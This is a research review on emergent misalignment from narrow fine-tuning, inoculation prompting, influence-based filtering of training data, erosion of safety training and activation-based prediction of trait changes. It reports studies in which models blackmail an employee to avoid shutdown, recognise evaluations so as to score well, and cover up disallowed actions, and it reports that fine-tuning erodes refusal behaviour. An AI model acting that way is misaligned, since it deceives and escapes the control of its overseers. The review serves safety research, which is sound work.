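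In the usual test, a model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. They explain the second result by saying that a well-meaning assistant could have written the same replies.

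| Training data | Requests | Replies | Broadly misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Coding tasks | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure code | The same tasks | Secure code | No |
| Teaching purpose | The same tasks, with a reason for wanting flaws | The same insecure code | No |
| Bad career advice | Career questions | Bad advice | Yes |

Text similarity would place the insecure set closest to datasets that produce different behaviour. The insecure set shares its requests with the secure set and its replies with the teaching set, so a measure based only on replies would put the insecure and teaching sets at distance zero. The bad career advice set shares neither requests nor replies with the insecure set, but it is the only other dataset in the table that makes a model broadly misaligned.

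### Bad advice and unpopular tastes

Most of the evidence on advice comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance, careers and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers caused a similar degree of broad misalignment for every subject. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model listed robbing a bank first among ways to make quick money. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not cause broad misalignment.

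The advice datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code. The way the advice was generated may also explain some of the agreement between subjects. One model wrote all the advice in the same format, so the datasets are probably more alike than you would expect from their subjects.

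A dataset can also cause emergent misalignment without containing harmful text. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on replies that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, measured a misalignment rate of 5.88% after training on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on a fondness for toilet humour and similar subjects. They compare these rates with the 4.01% that other researchers found after training on misaligned code. However, only 918 of the 1,200 answers from the model with unpopular tastes were coherent, so general damage to the model may explain some of its misalignment.

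Both the content and the format of the training examples affect how misaligned a model becomes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as short Python functions that return the advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice about coding. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions with the same content. A likely reason is that the test questions, like the advice versions, are conversational.

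Even differences in response length can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. But when Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) controlled for response length in *An Emergent Mirage*, this rapid realignment largely disappeared.

### Inoculation prompting

The teaching-purpose control looks like a special case of inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues add a system prompt asking for the unwanted trait to every training example, then test the model without it. With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual questions. The same prompt also worked for the unpopular tastes and for a dataset of reward hacking, in which the assistant games the way its work is graded. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that the method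 also substantially reduced misalignment in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. It was less effective when Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. On test questions with the same formatting instruction as those 90 examples, inoculation prompting reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, even after they excluded one of the ten runs, in which the method had failed.

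One explanation is that training changes a model less when the examples are already close to what it would do. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who studied the method at the same time, sketch a mathematical model of this. In a simple version, let $T$ be how often the training replies show a trait, and let $T_0$ be how often the untrained model shows it when given the training prompt. If a fraction $k$ of the change carries over to the test prompt, the trait becomes more common there by

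$$k\,(T - T_0).$$

Suppose 90% of training replies show the trait, and the model never shows it before training without an inoculation prompt. If we train without that prompt, the training and test prompts match, so the whole change carries over ($k=1$) and the trait rises by 90 percentage points. With an inoculation prompt, the model might already show the trait 80% of the time, so training adds only 10 points. If half of that carries over to the test prompt ($k=0.5$), the trait rises by 5 points there.

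If this is right, the effect of a dataset depends on what the model would have done with the same prompts. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B to reply in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German replies that all had the Alice prompt. As Bob, the model still replied in Spanish. A model that had skipped the first stage replied in German as Bob after the same training. The final dataset was identical in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from its text alone.

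A small change to the training text can also determine whether broad misalignment appears. Tan and colleagues trained models on the insecure code with one of two similar prompts. Both prompts described a model that writes code for users and is otherwise helpful and harmless. Adding that the code often contains a subtle error prevented broad misalignment, but adding only that users often ask for code did not. Most text embeddings would place these two training sets very close together.

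### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Whether the teaching-purpose control prevents misalignment depends on the test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it seven times and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, with a mention of preparing class materials, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%.

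Mixing in good data hides misalignment in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the usual questions. With a system prompt instruction to format answers as Python strings, the rates were 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. The behaviour distance between a model trained on this mixture and one trained only on the helpful conversations is therefore small without that instruction and large with it.

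Text similarity only partly predicts which prompts bring the behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used inoculation prompts while training Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Across many other prompts, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the prompt's textual similarity to the inoculation prompt, and 0.89 with the similarity of the model's activations to those on the training examples.

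The gap was much larger when the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, with a correlation of −0.24 for text and 0.90 for activations. These comparisons are between prompts, though, so they are weaker evidence about whole datasets.

### Which bad advice matters most

The examples in a bad-advice dataset do not contribute equally to emergent misalignment, even though all of them are bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by removing some examples and retraining. They used three of the datasets from Wang and colleagues, on cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples. Most of their experiments fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using LoRA.

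They scored the examples with influence functions, using misalignment itself as the output to explain:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 44 test questions from the misaligned model, and have another model score their alignment.
2. Subtract the average score for each question, so that better and worse answers count in opposite directions.
3. Use the resulting scores to weight the gradients of the answers, and estimate how strongly each training example pushes the model towards the worse ones.

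For each filter, they retrained the model 12 times, with four sets of initial LoRA weights and three orderings of the data. The results for career advice were:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard | No significant change |
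| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard, an open classifier for harmful requests and replies, can recognise bad advice, so failure to do so does not explain its weak results. On a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, it scored 0.9998 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance, while the influence scores reached 0.9171. Yet filtering the mixture by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering by WildGuard. An example's harmfulness is therefore not the same as its effect on the model, and a filter designed to find harmful text may remove the wrong examples.

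The influence scores predicted misalignment across their whole range. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Training on the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. Part of the difference may come from how well the models learned the narrow task of giving bad advice on the original subject. Training on the least influential 20% of examples also reduced such advice, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

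The effects of training examples are not additive here, although a linear datamodel assumes they are. Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. A well-chosen 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, compared with 20% for a different 5%.

It's unclear what makes an example influential. One of the highest-scoring replies tells a landscaper to learn interior design only by watching home-renovation programmes. Another suggests explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest-scoring replies recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not absurd.

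Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate how wrong and overconfident the advice in each example was. These ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by rating changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did. The length of an example and the model's loss on it had little predictive value.

The correlation with wrongness seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Their test may explain some of this conflict, because its grader treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them.

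Influence scores only partly carry over between models. On car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other subjects it was sometimes negative. Scores from the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only some of the disagreement between models. Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models still changed OLMo's misalignment, but generally less than using its own scores did.

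Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than unrelated ones. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the 14-billion-weight model worked best on the 7-billion-weight model, but they recovered only about half the effect of the 7-billion-weight model's own scores. This is discouraging for using a small model to find the dangerous examples for a larger one.

### Attributing a concept instead of an output

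An influence function explains a particular output, so it can pick up incidental details of that output. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends buying a weapon for revenge and adds remarks about identity checks and free-speech laws. Influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

Their alternative replaces the output with a concept. If $a(x)$ is the model's activation on a test input and $v$ is a direction in activation space associated with a trait such as "evil", the quantity to explain is

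$$f_v(x) = v^{\top} a(x).$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. Each training example now gets a score for how much it would strengthen the trait's direction, whatever words the model uses to express that trait. For the revenge answer, the highest-scoring data was about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, which contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. They filtered each dataset by the scores, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset led to an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected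 examples led to one about ten times higher.

However, these datasets were half benign, so a method could do well only by separating good examples from bad ones. WildGuard separates them almost perfectly for advice. Ranking examples that are all bad, as Paulo and colleagues did, is a harder test.

Concept Influence is also no faster than an ordinary influence function. For 1,000 examples, it took 1,170 seconds and the influence function took 1,161, excluding the time to prepare the Hessian. The simplest approximation skips the gradients and measures how far each training example's activation points in the trait's direction. It took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time, but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. A version that also compares each training reply with the model's own reply took 142 seconds and was more reliable.

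The simplest method worked best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the 57-second method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are low, so it's unclear how much the improvement would matter in practice.

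### One persona or several

The most popular explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns many characters, or personas, during pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so strengthening it is an easy way for the model to fit the training data. The same persona then affects the model's answers on every other subject. This would explain why such different datasets have similar effects.

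Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that often match recognisable concepts. A "toxic persona" feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Across the datasets they examined, the increase in this feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, though the models gave no misaligned answers in the test.

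Nine features besides the toxic persona could change the level of misalignment. Several were related to sarcasm, and different datasets strengthened different combinations. Models trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give absurd answers, while those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a wish for control or violations of privacy.

Li and colleagues object more strongly to the idea of a single persona. In OLMo, the directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it *more* misaligned.

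They also found that misbehaviour depends on how close a question is to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activations on each of 822 questions and its average activation on the training prompts. The farther a question was from the training prompts, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, because it uses averages over groups of questions and the best-performing layer of each model. Still, the trend did not appear when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. A complete switch to an evil persona would probably depend less on the subject of the question.

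Individual examples differ in influence, but this is weaker evidence against a shared persona, because some bad advice may strengthen it more than other advice does. The most influential examples also differ between models, which is harder to explain unless each model associates its malicious personas with somewhat different text. A family of overlapping personas fits the evidence better than a single one. The advice datasets seem to strengthen mostly the same personas, and insecure code strengthens others.

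Whether these datasets produce the same behaviour depends on how finely one measures it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often had very different rates of the individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of base model and dataset, so random variation between training runs may account for some of the differences.

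## Safety training data: how resemblance to later data and to tests matters

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken the effect of that training, even on harmless data such as ordinary instructions and answers. If a similarity measure could predict how much of the effect would remain, developers could use it to choose their safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a similarity measure could predict this.

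### Choosing safety data by similarity

Their safety data came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests. They paired 7,774 of these requests with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which typically refuses. They then compared this data with a later task as follows:

1. Pass every safety example and every example of the later task through a chat model that has had no safety training, and record the last layer's activations at the final token of each reply.
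2. For each safety example, average its cosine similarity with all the examples of the later task.
3. Take the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples with the highest averages, the same number with the lowest, and a random set of the same size.
4. Train a base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus one of these subsets, then fine-tune it on the later task.
5. Give the model a standard set of harmful requests and have a classifier count the harmful responses.

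The experiments used two sizes each of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Two of the later datasets were ordinary: Alpaca, with 52,000 instructions and answers, and SAMSum, with 16,000 chat conversations and their summaries. The other two had only 100 examples each and were chosen because they weaken safeguards. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning on SAMSum.

| Model | No safety data | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,774 |
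|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 85.0 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.0 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.0 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 58.3 | 52.3 |

In 31 of 32 comparisons across models, tasks and subset sizes, the least similar safety data led to fewer harmful responses than the most similar. The average difference was 6 percentage points. Hsiung and colleagues report a largest difference of 10.33 points, but their results for Gemma-2-2B include one of 20 points.

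The pattern also held when they added either of two defences to the later fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B. One defence mixes some safety examples into the new data. With the 5,000 least similar safety examples, it reduced harmful responses after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 39.7% to 17.3%. This 22.4-point drop is much larger than the 5 points gained by choosing the least similar examples over the most similar ones.

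The direction of the effect is too consistent to be chance, but many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The rates mostly differ by multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests about 300 test requests. With that many requests and a true rate of 40%, each measured rate has a standard error of almost 3 points. Variation between training runs adds to this error, and Hsiung and colleagues report no repeated runs.

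The two subsets of 5,000 also share at least 2,226 examples, because there were only 7,774 to choose from. The subsets of 1,000 share none, and the average difference between them was somewhat larger (6.9 points, compared with 5.2).

### Why similar safety data might work less well

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting. If the safety data resemble the later task, the model learns its safeguards on a narrow range of text, and further training on the same kind of text undoes them. They describe the different versions of a model as equally safe before the later fine-tuning and differing only afterwards.

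That is true of Llama-2-7B but not of the other three models. The next table shows the rate of harmful responses with the most similar safety data minus the rate with the least similar, in percentage points. The "after" columns are averages over the four later tasks.

| Model | 5,000 examples, before | 5,000 examples, after | 1,000 examples, before | 1,000 examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
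| Llama-2-13B | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 |

With 5,000 examples, the average gap was 5.3 points before the later fine-tuning and 5.2 after it. With 1,000 examples, it grew from 3.7 to 6.9 points, mostly because of Gemma-2-2B. Much of the effect therefore seems to arise because the most similar examples produce weaker safeguards even before the later fine-tuning.

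One possible reason is that these examples are less diverse. Averaging cosine similarities over the $n$ examples of the later task reduces the whole task to one direction:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(u,v_j)=\hat u\cdot\bar v.$$

Here $\hat u$ is the safety example's activation vector $u$ scaled to length 1, and $\bar v$ is the average of the task's vectors $v_j$, each also scaled to length 1. The vectors of high-scoring examples must all point in roughly the same direction, while those of low-scoring examples can point in many directions.

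In two dimensions, for instance, suppose $\bar v$ points along 0°. Safety examples at 10° and −10° both score high and have a cosine of 0.94 with each other, while examples at 80° and −80° both score low and have a cosine of −0.94. A low-similarity subset may therefore cover a wider range of harmful requests. Testing this would require subsets that differ in their similarity to the task but are equally diverse.

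Neither explanation easily accounts for the results from the random subsets. These subsets should be diverse, and their similarity to the task is intermediate, yet they led to the most harmful responses in five of the eight comparisons on Alpaca.

Resemblance to the test could also matter. The safety examples least like ordinary instructions may be the most blatantly harmful requests, and the test consists of such requests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of the small datasets consists of harmful requests with harmful answers. The safety examples least similar to that dataset should also be the least like the test, yet they still did better in seven of eight comparisons.

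On the two ordinary tasks, training on all 7,774 examples led to fewer harmful responses than training on the least similar 5,000 in seven of eight cases. The full set contains all the highly similar examples, so including them generally did more good than harm. The findings above are therefore not a reason for developers to delete safety data that resembles a later task.

### Training data that resembles the test

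Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the resemblance between training data and a test. They wanted to fix agentic misalignment, a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude models and in other companies' models. The tests put a model in a fictional situation where it works autonomously, has a goal, and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

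They first tried training the model on scenarios like the test. Claude wrote thousands of these, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. Fine-tuning on those transcripts reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

The replies made a large difference. Kutasov and colleagues generated new replies with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but the new replies more often explained why. Training on the new replies reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, or about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

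The second kind of data resembled the test much less. In it, a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model takes no action itself. In one conversation, a security architect at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in charge of the riskier decisions.

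| Training data | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like cases, ordinary replies | 15% |
| Test-like cases, replies with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the replies | 19% |

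Training on the advice data gave the same result with about 1/28 as many tokens, and the improvement was broader. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. On an older version of these audits, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

Resemblance to the tests probably did help on them, but the advice data's better replies probably more than made up for lacking it. Its results therefore don't show that less similar data is better in itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the advice data did much worse on the tests than test-like data with ethical reasoning (19% against 3%), although it was also a far smaller dataset.

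The advice data was also closer to the problem than its format suggests. To generate it, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Models trained on the two datasets learn related lessons, even though the data looks different.

Format alone doesn't explain the original failure either. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because its safety training was almost entirely chat, whereas the tests have it use tools on its own. But the advice data was also chat, and it nearly eliminated the misbehaviour.

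Data even less like the tests also helped. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well reduced misbehaviour on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%, though few of them had anything to do with blackmail.

### How far alignment training generalises

A model trained on scenarios that resemble a test may do well on that test without behaving better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

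It may also have recognised the tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A model can therefore have a low misalignment rate on a familiar kind of test because it recognises the test, even if it hasn't learned to behave well.

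Training aimed at particular tests can sometimes generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all.

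Even so, alignment training doesn't yet prevent all serious misbehaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. The update says the work of Anthropic's interpretability team is needed partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

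### What a similarity score can tell a developer

"Similar" means different things in the two studies. Hsiung and colleagues compare two training datasets, one for safety and one for a later task, by calculating a cosine between activations. Kutasov and colleagues compare training data with a test and judge the similarity themselves, mainly by who faces the dilemma and whether the model has to act. They don't calculate a score, so their results don't show how well a cosine would have predicted the outcome.

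A similarity measure dominated by subject and format might well have predicted the wrong result, because it would place two pairs of datasets close together despite their different effects. The two versions of the test-like data use the same kind of scenario, and the model avoids the unethical option in both, yet one left misbehaviour at 15% and the other at 3%. Improving the replies in the advice data made an even larger difference, although the users' questions stayed the same.

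Hsiung and colleagues' results give a developer who knows the later task a modest reason to prefer the less similar set when choosing between equally large sets of safety data. They don't support using less data or identify a score below which fine-tuning is safe. With the 5,000 least similar safety examples, the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on SAMSum ranged from 35.7% to 76.7%, depending on the model. That range is several times larger than the effect of similarity in any of the four models.

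Similarity between training data and a test is more useful for interpreting a result than for predicting it. A good score on a test that closely resembles the training data is weak evidence about behaviour in other situations, so the developer needs separate audits. The same score on a very different test is stronger evidence that the training has generalised.

Even a perfect comparison of two safety datasets would leave out what the model learned before training on them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed.

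## Predicting behaviour changes from a model's activations

To account for what a model has already learned, researchers can pass the new training data through it and record its activations. They average these activations over the dataset and measure how far the average lies along a direction in activation space associated with a trait such as sycophancy. If the data lie further along this direction than the model's usual replies do, fine-tuning on them should strengthen the trait. The method doesn't change any weights, so it takes much less computation than training. It also keeps the sign of the effect, which Task2Vec discards.

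### Finding a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*:

1. Write two opposing prompts, one that asks for the trait (such as "evil") and one that asks for its opposite ("harmless").
2. Have the model answer the same questions with each prompt.
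3. Have another model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail on either.
4. At one layer, average the activations over each set of remaining answers, and subtract the "harmless" average from the "evil" one.

To check the result, researchers add the direction to the model's activations while it writes. The trait should then become stronger.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Vectors that could strengthen these traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked on the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so quite different vectors can strengthen the same trait, and they might well rank a set of datasets differently.

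### Subtracting the model's own replies

*Persona Vectors* compares each training reply with the reply the model would have written itself. For a dataset $D$ with prompts $x_i$ and replies $y_i$, let $y'_i$ be the model's own reply to $x_i$, let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation over a reply, and let $v$ be the trait direction, scaled to length 1. The projection difference, averaged over the dataset, is

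$$P_v(D)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} v^{\top}\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y'_i)\big].$$

The subtraction has the same purpose as $T-T_0$ in the simple account of inoculation prompting: it allows for what the model already does.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. Flattering answers average $(5,3)$ and candid ones $(2,-1)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the direction for flattery is $v=(0.6,0.8)$. Now compare two datasets:

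| Dataset | Average training reply | Average own reply | Projection of training reply | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you letters | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3) | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Code reviews that praise bad code | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The letters are more flattering than the code reviews, but the model already writes letters like that. Training on the code reviews should change the model more, because they are far from what it would have written.

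Kowal and colleagues show how this formula relates to influence functions. Their Concept Influence estimates how a training example would change the activation along $v$ on a particular test input. Two simplifications turn it into

$$v^{\top}\nabla_{a}L,$$

where $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. One simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The other does the same to the matrix that describes how a change made at the training input carries over to the test input. Replacing the gradient with the difference between the two replies' activations then gives the projection difference, up to a constant.

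The second simplification is more worrying because it removes the test input from the formula, so an example gets the same score whether the test question is about medicine or poetry. This may explain why the method works less well when the training data are very different from the test data. In Kowal and colleagues' filtering experiments, projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions when the trait was "evil", but the projection difference was less reliable than the influence methods on mistaken maths solutions.

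A projection difference of 2.6 also isn't enough on its own to predict how flattering the trained model will be. To predict that, someone has to train the same model on several datasets and measure how the trait changed for each.

### Adding the data to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a trait direction in *From Data to Behavior*. They call the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training Data2Behavior. Their method averages the model's activations at the last token of each training example, giving a vector $h^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$. It then adds this vector to the activations while the untrained model answers a test question:

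$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model now names pandas more often when asked "What is your favourite animal?", the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues tested this on subliminal-learning data, in which GPT-4o did not detect the hidden preference even when told exactly what to look for. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

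| Target | Before training | After training on ordinary data | After training on biased data | Prediction for biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York | 75.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

(Where ordinary data changed a rate only slightly, the table shows no change.)

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan prediction has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the New York prediction is wrong by about 80 percentage points. The column for ordinary data helps explain the New York error, because training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated New York from the answers. Most of the fall therefore had nothing to do with the hidden preference. Compared with that control, the biased data raised the rate by 2.6 points. The method may have found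 the preference for New York, but it did not predict the much larger fall that fine-tuning caused in general.

The way Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ weakens the claim that these are predictions. They tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result". If "best" means closest to the trained model, they chose $\alpha$ using the result they were supposed to predict. An appendix describes a different rule, which is to choose the largest strength that brings out the behaviour while the model still writes coherently. That rule doesn't require the trained model. But if the aim is to get as much of the behaviour as possible, and zero is one of the options, the prediction can never be lower than the starting rate, so the rule could not have predicted the fall for New York.

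The predicted rate depends heavily on the strength chosen. With 32 training examples, the predicted rate for Reagan was 18.8% at a strength of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3, where the model's text starts to break down. A fairer test would choose the strength using some datasets and then predict the results for others.

Negative strengths provide a useful check, because subtracting the data should have the opposite effect to adding them. For Reagan, a strength of −1 did lower the rate, from 9.4% to between 4.4% and 6.8%, depending on how many examples Wang and colleagues averaged. The results were less clear in a safety test, which used 100 harmless instructions on safety topics and measured how often attack prompts got an unsafe answer. The untrained model's rate was 40.75%. Adding the data at a strength of 2 raised it to 47.25%, but subtracting them at the same strength raised it to 48.00%,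 so much of the predicted increase may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything in the data. Actual training raised the rate only to 41.85%. The check worked better for 100 instructions on other topics, where adding the data raised the rate to 52.10% and subtracting them left it almost unchanged. But the prediction was again too high, since training raised the rate only to 44.85%.

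The method greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and overestimated both of these. The predicted sizes are unsurprisingly unreliable, because an average doesn't depend on how many examples there are or how long the model trains on them. At a strength of 2, the method predicted 17.6% for Reagan whether it used 4 examples or 256. The actual rate was 98.4% after three passes through 8,747 examples.

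Prediction takes less computation than training, though the savings are not always large. On Qwen3-14B, a prediction took 449 seconds for pandas, compared with 2,519 for training, and 459 seconds for New York, compared with 1,708. Every example in these datasets came from a biased model. Mixing in ordinary data would weaken the signal in the average, and Wang and colleagues leave that case for future work.

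### Predicting changes in 265 values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* covers more than one suspected preference. It tries to predict which of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" or "mental health sensitivity", will strengthen after training and which will weaken.

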